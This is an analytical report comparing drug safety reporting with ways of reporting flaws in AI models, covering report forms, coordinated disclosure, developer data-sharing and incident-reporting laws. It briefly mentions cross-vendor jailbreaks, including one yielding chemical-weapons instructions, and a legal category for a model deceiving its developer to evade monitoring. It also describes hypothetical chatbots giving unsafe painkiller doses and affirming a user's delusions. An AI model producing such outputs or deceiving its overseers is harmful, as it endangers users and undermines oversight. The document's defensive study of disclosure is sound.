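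For faults like this, statistics on reports would mainly help staff decide what to test first. An AI company could set a lower alarm threshold than a drug regulator, because running 1,000 prompts costs far less than a study of patients. It would still need to base the prompts on user reports. Testing with plain English questions about painkillers would miss a fault that appears only in Spanish or after a long conversation.

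Harms that build up over weeks of conversation are harder to test for. Testers can simulate long conversations and check whether the model encourages false beliefs, but these simulations don't show how often real users come to harm. Investigators would still need users' reports and studies of the people affected to find that out.

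## What should a report contain, and how does it reach every affected developer?

Whether anyone can confirm a fault depends heavily on what the reporter wrote down. Drug regulators have a common standard for what a report should contain and have measured how often reports fall short of it. AI companies have no common standard, and a report sent to one company usually doesn't reach the others, even when their models have the same flaw.

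### How assessors judge whether a drug was the cause

A valid drug report identifies a patient, a reporter, a drug and an event, which is enough to open a case. To judge whether the drug caused the event, an assessor also needs to know when the patient started and stopped the drug, when the reaction began, what else the patient was taking and what happened next. Companies and regulators exchange these details in a shared electronic format based on the international guideline ICH E2B. Each fact has its own field, and reactions are recorded with standard medical codes (MedDRA), so a company can send a case to a regulator abroad without anyone retyping it.

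Many assessors then use a questionnaire that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping it or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient restarted it? | +2 | −1 |
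| Could something else have caused the reaction? | −1 | +2 |
| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find the drug at toxic levels? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction get worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

An answer of "don't know" always scores 0. The drug is rated a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, a probable cause if it is 5 to 8, a possible cause if it is 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause if it is lower.

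An incomplete report can make a real drug reaction look less likely. Suppose a patient gets a rash two days after starting a drug known to cause rashes. A doctor examines the rash, finds no other explanation and sees it fade once the patient stops the drug. That case scores 7, which is rated probable. If the patient restarted the drug and the rash came back, the case would score 9. But if the report left out whether the patient stopped the drug and whether anything else could explain the rash, the original case would score only 4.

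The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) have another system that relies on judgement instead of points. Its main categories are certain, probable, possible and unlikely. A case usually rates no higher than "possible" if another drug or illness could explain it. Two other categories cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can assess because the information is insufficient or contradictory.

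### How complete drug reports are

Reports that come through drug companies are much less complete than those that patients and clinicians send directly. Thomas Moore's group at the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, examined about 847,000 reports that the FDA received in the year to March 2014. They called a report "reasonably complete" if it gave the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. Pharmafile reported that 85% of serious reports sent directly to the FDA met this modest standard, compared with 49.4% of those from manufacturers, which supplied over 96% of all cases. At the four worst companies, the figure was 15% or less, according to Drug Topics. The group's later peer-reviewed study, *Completeness of Serious Adverse Drug Event Reports* (Moore, Furberg and colleagues, 2016), examined serious reports from all of 2014.

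The gap also appears in other countries and other years. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* covers reports to the Canadian and British regulators from 2014 to 2023.

| Who reported | Canada: average completeness | Canada: all six items present | UK: average completeness | UK: all four items present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 82% | 53% | 80% | 38% |
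| Health professionals | 82% | 49% | 82% | 47% |
| Drug companies | 57% | 15% | 69% | 21% |

Consumers' reports were, on average, about as complete as professionals'. Company reports may be less complete because companies have to pass on second-hand accounts, including ones they can't follow up. A complete report can still be inaccurate, for example if its dates are wrong.

UMC uses a stricter measure called vigiGrade. Its *Technical description of vigiGrade Completeness score* explains that a report loses marks for missing or invalid information. The largest penalty is for omitting the time between starting the drug and falling ill, because it is needed to judge whether the drug caused the illness. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* applied the score to 8,438 reports and found that 28% of those about deaths were well documented, compared with 9% of the rest.

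Given these figures, AI companies shouldn't assume that ordinary users will send worse reports than experts, at least on simple facts. They should also expect a hospital or shop to leave out details when it passes on a complaint about a model it has built into its own product.

### What an AI report needs

Most of the items in a drug report have a counterpart in a report about an AI model.

| | Drug report | AI report |
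|---|---|---|
| Product | Name, dose, batch number | Exact model version and mode, and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product |
| Conditions | Other medicines, existing illnesses | System prompt (the operator's standing instructions), randomness settings, tools, memory, earlier messages |
| Event | Symptoms and test results | Full prompts and outputs |
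| Timing | Dates of first dose and first symptom | Time of the conversation, and its session identifier if there is one |
| Recurrence | Whether the reaction returned on restarting | Number of failures and number of tries |
| Severity | Death, hospital stay, lasting disability | Harm to one user, and harm to society if the fault is common |
| Who knows | Earlier reports of the same case | Which other developers know, and whether the flaw is public or soon will be |

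Current forms don't ask for much of this information. Longpre and colleagues found that most of the reporting systems they surveyed collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box. Only two, run by Google and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Developers want to know this early because they need to handle a flaw that is already on social media before other reports.

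Severity is harder to state than the other items because developers don't agree on a scale. Software security has a common one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to use. These criteria suit jailbreaks but would miss a model that flatters its users too much. Academics who advised on FLARE-AI pointed out that such a fault can look minor in one conversation but be serious across millions.

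A form can also include questions that reporters can't answer. The same academics doubted that reporters could know whether training data or a system prompt had caused a fault, especially when the developer publishes neither. Developers can fill in some fields themselves. With the user's consent, a button beside each of the model's answers could attach the model version, settings and conversation, so the user only has to explain what was wrong.

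### What reproduction can settle

A developer with a good report can often skip the kind of guesswork in Naranjo's questionnaire. If staff suspect that a certain phrasing triggers unsafe dosing advice, they can run the prompt with and without that phrasing and compare the failure rates.

Developers need to run a reported prompt many times, because a model can answer it differently on each try. A fault that appears in 15% of replies has an 85% chance of not appearing in a single test, so a developer who tries the prompt once has little basis for closing the report as "could not reproduce". In 20 tests, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 4% (0.85^20). If a fault appears in only 1% of replies, it takes about 300 tests to make the chance of missing it similarly low.

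Reproduction can also fail because the company has changed the model since the conversation. The website may not show a version number. In such cases, a saved transcript and session identifier are the best remaining evidence.

Even a successful reproduction shows only how the model behaves. In the case of the user whose father became ill after a chatbot told him to double his tablets, the developer can confirm from its logs that the model gave this advice and can measure how often it does so. But whether the tablets made the father ill is still a medical question, and Naranjo's questions about timing, recovery and other causes still apply.

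The difficulty is greatest when harm develops over months of conversation. Suppose a man comes to believe that his neighbours are spying on him, and his chatbot has agreed with him throughout. Developers could replay his messages to see whether the model tends to agree with such beliefs, but that would not show whether he would have formed the belief without the chatbot. An assessor would have to ask whether the belief came before the conversations, whether it weakened when he stopped using the chatbot, and whether illness, drugs or isolation could explain it. Restarting the conversations to see whether the belief returns would be unethical. A form for harms of this kind should therefore record dates, changes in use and other possible causes, as a drug report does.

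### What the FLARE-AI survey found

The most detailed study of AI reporting forms is FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026. They compared 12 reporting systems. Two belong to OpenAI, one to Anthropic and one to Google, and the other eight belong to security bodies, incident databases and similar organisations, including the OECD. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people who worked for AI developers. Some security researchers tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had found.

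Longpre and colleagues describe five design problems. The first is that reporters struggle to find the right channel or to learn what will happen to their report. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes. Of the 12 systems, only three accept anonymous reports, nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations.

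The systems also differ in what they accept and how they classify it. Some take only security vulnerabilities and others only incidents. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its bounty programme. Each database uses its own categories of harm, so reports from different databases can't easily be combined.

Third, the forms collect very different amounts of information. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has 53. Reporters wanted short forms, and recipients wanted detail. Both preferences are reasonable, because people submit fewer reports when the form is long, but short forms don't give staff enough information to act on.

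The fourth problem is that AI developers don't pass reports on to competitors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they do, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

Finally, only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, had guidance on material that is illegal to possess, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A researcher who attaches such an image to a report as evidence may be committing a crime.

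### The FLARE-AI form

Longpre and colleagues built their own form to address these problems. Its first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the third stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions come next, so someone reporting a biased model response doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods.

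A report must include six fields: a reporter identifier, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters who know more can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps for reproducing the flaw. The result is a machine-readable file that recipients can load into their own databases or convert to their own format, much as regulators do with E2B. The reporter can download the file and send it privately, or select developers, security bodies and databases to receive it. The reporting system stores nothing centrally by default.

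The design is sensible, but nobody has shown that it works better than what it would replace. Longpre and colleagues left its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Their early user sessions led only to improvements such as clearer wording, and the people they consulted were mostly from North America and Europe.

Adoption of FLARE-AI was also at an early stage in mid-2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the launch announcement, called the system a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. One working connection is to CERT/CC, where staff review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Reports can therefore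 reach developers that have no direct connection to FLARE-AI.

### Why one flaw affects several developers

Different companies' models often share weaknesses because the companies train them on similar data with similar methods. A flaw in one model also spreads when other companies build products on it or, if its weights are open, download and adapt it.

In 2025 two people separately reported jailbreaks that worked on most of the leading chatbots with almost no change in wording. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services for one jailbreak and seven for the other. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own but thought the number of affected services increased the risk.

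In this case, CERT/CC told five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days' warning and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot was listed as affected, but the case record shows no notice to Microsoft. According to the published note, various companies had changed their services to block the jailbreaks. But the note includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which described the problem as a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. Readers can't tell from the note which of the others made a fix.

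### Ways of reaching other developers

The simplest route is for the finder to report the flaw to every affected developer, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Some companies also provide nowhere suitable to send a report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI's safety address in October 2025, with evidence of chemical weapons instructions. The only reply was automated.

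A finder may also have agreed to keep the finding confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work for organisations involved in AI safety research, argue that the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons bounties don't clearly allow participants to tell other affected developers. A flaw reported under those terms might therefore go unfixed in other models. By contrast, Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement and allows researchers to report the same jailbreak to other companies.

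CERT/CC takes over most of this work from the finder. It has coordinated software disclosures since 1988, and its staff can contact many companies and publish a note that no single company can suppress. But its background is in software security, so a report that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish would be an unusual case.

Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standard flaw reports of all kinds to everyone affected. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that the team was in talks about a pilot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks. It would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, tell every affected developer and relevant government body at the same time, and publish figures on how long fixes take. Simultaneous notice would avoid the uneven warning times of the 2025 case, but neither proposal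 would oblige a developer to act.

Developers already share some findings among themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the participating members and says they may use the information only for safety and security work. This restriction, along with legal safeguards covering trade secrets and competition law, makes it easier for rivals to take part.

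This exchange is fast and private, but it leaves large gaps. Three of the eight services in the 2025 jailbreak case (DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral) belong to companies outside the group. The agreement focuses on extreme risks, so it probably would not cover the painkiller flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* states that members have shared jailbreaks and used what they learned to improve their models, but it gives no counts or examples that outsiders could check. It also announces plans to try sharing with other AI companies.

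More channels are on the way. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chipmaker NVIDIA, has announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The US government has Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government had oversold it, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Unless these bodies accept each other's reports, finders will have even more reporting forms to choose from.

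### Wider sharing and the risk of leaks

Sending a report to more organisations raises the risk of a leak. If each organisation independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report before a fix was ready, the risk would rise from 2% with one recipient to about 22% with 12 (1 − 0.98^12). A central store of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers, which is one reason for FLARE-AI not to keep copies of reports.

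One safeguard is to let the people who have to fix a flaw control who hears about it. OpenAI has a five-stage plan for disclosing software flaws that AI finds, based on experience with the programming language PHP. The plan lets the software's maintainers decide who learns first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

Keeping a jailbreak secret is also risky, because attackers can find it independently and a company that hasn't heard about it can't block it. How widely to share a report depends mostly on whether it would help someone do harm. Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, but treats most problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category. A report that a chatbot recommends too many painkillers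 can go to every developer at once. For a dangerous jailbreak, a coordinator could send the working prompts only to affected developers and a short warning to everyone else.

Wider sharing also creates more work for recipients. If a report goes to 12 companies, 12 teams have to read it. *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026) reports that some maintainers of open-source software have already stopped accepting AI-generated security reports. A coordinator who removes duplicates and tests each flaw once would reduce this work.

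### One report from submission to triage

Suppose a pharmacist notices that chatbot A sometimes gives a dangerous painkiller dose when the question is part of a story. She tries 20 versions of the question and gets three unsafe answers. She then tries chatbot B and gets two.

On a form like FLARE-AI's, she answers that she knows of no harm so far, that an attacker would have little use for the flaw, and that it doesn't involve child abuse material. She gives the version of A shown on its website, the time, her 20 prompts with all the replies, and the safe limit from the drug's label. She notes that the flaw isn't public and selects both developers as recipients.

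Developer A's triage team first checks whether the report is valid. Her three failures in 20 are consistent with a true rate from 3% to 38%, so staff run each prompt ten more times on the same version. They get 26 unsafe doses in 200 replies, or 13%. When they ask the same questions without the story, they get one unsafe dose in 200 replies, which confirms that the story raises the rate. They also search for similar reports and find four vague complaints about medicines, which they link to the case.

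Next the team judges severity and urgency. An overdose could kill someone, so the potential harm to an individual is high. Usage data suggest that people ask about 2,000 questions of this kind a week, which would mean about 260 unsafe answers a week. The team accepts the report as high priority, passes it that day to the staff responsible for medical safety, and tells the pharmacist it has done so.

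Developer B's team runs the prompts through its programming interface and finds no unsafe answers in 200. The team keeps the case open and asks the pharmacist how she reached the model. She had used it through another company's health app, a detail the report form did not require. When the team adds the app's system prompt and runs the test again, 18 of 200 answers are unsafe. The team accepts the report too, and contacts the app's maker, because the fault appears only when the app's instructions are combined with Developer B's model.

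## Should findings go to the developer or to a regulator?

The pharmacist who found the painkiller flaw sent her report to two developers. She could also have sent it to a government body, which would know less about the models but have no product to protect. Patients and doctors reporting drug problems have had the same choice for decades, and regulators' records show what can happen when a company receives the report first.

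### The two routes for drugs

In the United States, anyone who suspects a drug reaction can report it to the FDA or the manufacturer. Nearly all reports reach the FDA through manufacturers. The federal rule, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR), gives a manufacturer 15 calendar days to report any event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. For example, if the label lists only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. Manufacturers report everything else in batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year.

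The 15 days start when the company first receives the information, not when it decides the report is credible. For a spontaneous report, the company doesn't have to judge whether its drug was the cause, and sending the report to the FDA is not an admission that it was. The company must investigate each of these cases, pass on anything new within another 15 days, and keep its records for 10 years. If it fails to keep records and make the required reports, the FDA may withdraw approval of the drug.

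Europeans have the same choice, but their reports all go into one shared database. According to EUPATI's *EudraVigilance*, a guide for patients, people may report to their national authority or to the company. Both send the reports to the database, also called EudraVigilance, within 15 days for serious reactions and 90 days for others. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Companies' reporting of side effects* explains that the agency no longer takes reports directly from companies because it can read them in the database. Companies must monitor the database, where they can find reports that people made to the authorities.

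EudraVigilance received about 1.76 million reports in 2024, including follow-ups, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2024 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2025). The agency's staff reviewed 1,254 potential signals in detail, and its safety committee assessed 71 confirmed signals, about 92% of which drew partly on EudraVigilance data.

With a shared database, it matters less whom a patient tells, because the company and the authorities can eventually see the same report. Delays are still possible, because a reaction reported to a company doesn't reach the database until the company sends it on. The European Medicines Agency has been developing notices to show companies and national authorities how well they meet reporting deadlines.

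### How reliably companies pass reports on

In a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Paul Ma and colleagues examined 1.6 million reports of serious and unexpected events that the FDA had received between 2004 and June 2014. Drug companies missed the 15-day deadline for 9.94% of them, including more than 40,000 reports of deaths, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*.

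Reports of deaths were slightly more likely to be late. Companies sent 88% of them on time, compared with about 90% of other reports. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age and sex, the number of other drugs involved and who reported the event. The relative difference was larger for the longest delays. Companies took more than 90 days to send almost 6% of reports of deaths and 4% of the rest, as Andrews (2015) reported in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*.

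Ma and colleagues acknowledged that companies might spend longer checking a reported death. But the rule doesn't give them extra time for that, and checking is hard to accept as a reason for a delay of several months. The true number of late reports may also be higher, because companies report their own receipt dates and can avoid the deadline by classing an event as less than serious. According to Andrews, the FDA has sent companies letters complaining about both practices.

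Medical device makers have done worse. They have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues studied 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022 (*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, 2025). About 71% arrived on time, 4.5% arrived between 31 and 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event, and 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days. The other 15% had missing or invalid dates.

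Descriptions of the study differ because of those undated reports. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts over 1.2 million reports as missing the deadline, including about 685,000 without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late.

For devices, unlike drugs, reports of the worst outcomes were the least likely to be late. About 7% of death reports were demonstrably late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. So the drug study doesn't show that companies in general hold back their worst news. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the device delays, so a regulator could have dealt with much of the problem by following up with a handful of companies.

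Neither study could show how many patients were harmed because a report was late. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* recalculated when standard statistical tests would have raised an alarm if every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction. For muscle breakdown with the statin rosuvastatin, two of the tests would have raised an alarm within about a month of the drug's launch, instead of after five to seven months. Faster reporting by companies would account for only part of that gain, because patients and doctors also take time to report.

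Some drug companies have withheld safety information. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* reports that three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs.

Ma and colleagues suggested that doctors and patients report directly to the FDA. Rita Redberg, the journal's editor, agreed in a note quoted in Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015). The earlier evidence on quality also supports this, since reports sent directly to the FDA were much more complete than those from manufacturers.

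Nobody could do either of these studies on AI companies today. The researchers could measure delays only because manufacturers had to state when they received each report. AI developers have no general duty to record when an outside finding arrived or to report that date to anyone.

### Publication as a way to make developers act

An outsider who reports a flaw to an AI developer usually can't force the company to fix it, but she can publish the flaw. If she tells the company the publication date in advance, it has time to prepare a fix and a reason not to delay.

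The AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to have a policy for disclosing findings. Transluce published its policy in August 2026, and it is useful because it explains when a developer should not expect advance notice.

The policy defines a security vulnerability narrowly. The fault must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely considered undesirable. It must also be one that could give malicious users real help in causing concrete harm in the near term, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. Ordinary cybersecurity holes usually qualify, as do a small number of severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks.

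Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability of this kind before the public. If the system has already been publicly released, Transluce will generally wait no more than 60 days before publishing. The two sides can agree on a longer wait if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

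Transluce calls most other faults behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech and harmful responses to people with mental health problems. It decides case by case whether to give the developer any advance notice of these flaws. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime.

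Jailbreaks and flattery call for different treatment because attackers could use a published jailbreak until the developer blocked it, whereas users who know that a model flatters them can be more careful or choose another product. Waiting to publish also achieves little if nobody knows how to fix the fault. A developer can often block a particular jailbreak within weeks, but making a model less prone to flattery may be an unsolved research problem.

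The painkiller flaw would be a behavioural one, since it harms ordinary users without anyone exploiting it. A fix looks feasible, which is a reason to tell the developer first. But people could take an unsafe dose during a 60-day wait, and a public warning would help them avoid it. Giving the developer a few days' notice before the warning would be easier to defend than giving it 60.

Under Transluce's definition, a dangerous jailbreak with no known fix would not count as a security vulnerability, so the developer would lose its usual right to advance notice even though publication could do great harm. To address this, Transluce makes an exception for hazardous information, which lets it withhold details that would mainly help attackers. The exception applies especially to models with open weights.

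The policy has several other exceptions:

- Transluce may give no notice to a developer that offers researchers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against them. This gives developers a practical reason to adopt one.
- It may keep back some of the prompts it used, so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the underlying fault or only blocked the examples it received.
- It may remove personal information.
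- If it has signed a confidentiality agreement in return for special access, that agreement may override the policy.

The last exception matters most for the design of a reporting system, because evaluators with special access are likely to find the most.

Even without a contract, the threat of publication works only if somebody will pay attention. Transluce can attract press coverage, but the developer knows that a user who got one bad answer about painkillers probably can't.

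In software security, deadlines for fixing bugs are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers bugs the company finds in other people's software, not flaws outsiders find in Claude. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity bugs and 45 days to fix others, down from 90. Bugs under active attack will keep their seven-day deadline. Anthropic reasons that the 90-day norm assumed people would write fixes at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the same bug soon. AI models now help write fixes, and a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another.

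The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, which attackers can also search for with AI. It applies less well to behavioural flaws that a developer can fix only by retraining and retesting the model. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not yet published some serious bugs past its existing 90-day deadline, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. A deadline puts less pressure on a company that has reason to expect an extension.

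### What governments require in December 2026

Several governments now require AI developers to report incidents. Most of these laws require a report when there has been harm or there is a prospect of catastrophe, so they rarely cover an outside evaluator's evidence that a model *could* do harm.

| Route | Who must report | What they must report | Does it cover an outside test result with no resulting harm? |
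|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Very rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Probably very rarely, as its key definitions follow California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Large frontier developers | Besides other duties, they need an annual independent audit from 2028 | Not through the audit, though an auditor might check how the developer handled one |
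| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Their developers | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Not as an incident, but the code of practice provides another route |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | No |
| US and UK testing agreements | Nobody has a general duty | The institutes test models and give developers feedback | Yes, but only for the institutes' own tests |
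| Paris Call | Nobody (it is voluntary) | Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents | It promises outside testing "where appropriate" but has no set route for results |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

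Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. They are death or injury caused by theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain types, such as an attack with a biological weapon. If the painkiller flaw killed a user, the developer would not have to report the death to California.

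Developers must report one kind of incident even if it causes no harm. This is when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to bring it out, so a developer might have to report deception during an ordinary coding task but not the same behaviour in such an evaluation. The exclusion avoids penalising developers for testing, but it also leaves out some of the clearest evidence that anyone is likely to get.

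Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential online portal for both the public and developers. Under the law, the office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Anyone who reports must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a researcher who has found a flaw but no incident can't submit a valid report.

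Outside findings can reach the developer or the public in two other ways. Every frontier developer must publish a way to contact it, but the law doesn't require it to reply. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how involved third-party evaluators were. The developer writes these summaries, so the public gets the developer's account of the evaluations.

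New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive reports. Under the wording reproduced by IRMI, an insurance education company, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The act defines catastrophic risk the same way California's law does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

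The strictness of a reporting deadline depends on when the period starts as well as how long it is. Drug companies have 15 days from receiving a report, and California gives AI developers 15 days from discovering an incident. New York allows only 72 hours, but in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor described that period as starting once the developer has determined that an incident has occurred. On that reading, a developer could spend a month deciding whether an event qualifies and still report on time. The drug rule leaves much less room for such a delay.

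Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor might find that a developer had ignored outside findings it had promised to consider. But the audits happen only once a year and don't give outsiders a place to send reports.

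The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. It includes any death or serious harm to a person's health that an AI system directly or indirectly causes, as well as violations of fundamental rights and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A single death from the painkiller flaw could therefore count.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives signatories two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harms.

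Outside test results can also reach a regulator through the code before anyone is harmed. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report on each covered model and are asked to include any available reports from independent evaluators who helped test it. This doesn't help an academic who finds a flaw without the developer's involvement.

Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for most uses by up to 16 months.

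In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. These agreements suit findings where no harm has occurred yet, because the tests are meant to find dangerous abilities before anyone misuses them. But the agreements are voluntary, and they don't require the institutes to accept and pass on other outsiders' findings.

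Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported.

Even with these routes, an independent researcher who finds a serious flaw that has not yet hurt anyone can tell the developer or publish the finding, but in most cases no government body has to look at it.

### Comparing the routes

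It is better to send findings to the developer first when speed and technical knowledge matter most. The developer has the logs, the exact model version and the staff who can change it. A regulator that received the pharmacist's report would have to ask the developer for most of this. The regulator's one advantage in knowledge is that it can compare reports about several companies.

Regulators are more independent than developers, who have to judge how serious a fault in their own product is. The drug and device studies show that companies are sometimes late even when they have a legal deadline. Sending a report to a regulator as well creates a record that the company doesn't control.

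It isn't clear how far that record would protect the person who made it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law protects some of a developer's own employees from retaliation, but not outside evaluation providers. An evaluator who reported a finding to the state could lose future work.

Confidentiality has drawbacks whether findings go to the developer or to a regulator. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which keeps dangerous details from attackers and trade secrets from competitors. The exemption also means outsiders may be unable to check what happened to a report. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without names. The FDA, by contrast, publishes individual drug reports with patients' identities removed.

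AI regulators have far less power to compel companies to act than drug regulators do. The FDA can ultimately take a drug off the market. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. It can impose these fines for failing to report, making misleading statements or breaking the developer's own published safety framework. The law doesn't authorise the state to order a fix. But if a developer's framework promised to act on outside findings within a set time, breaking that promise could lead to a fine.

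Staffing may be the biggest practical obstacle to relying on regulators. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024. The seven databases that the FDA is replacing cost about $37 million a year to operate. Sending every complaint about a chatbot to a body of the institute's size would make the serious ones hard to find. New York partly addresses this by charging large developers a share of the costs of administering its disclosure rules, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

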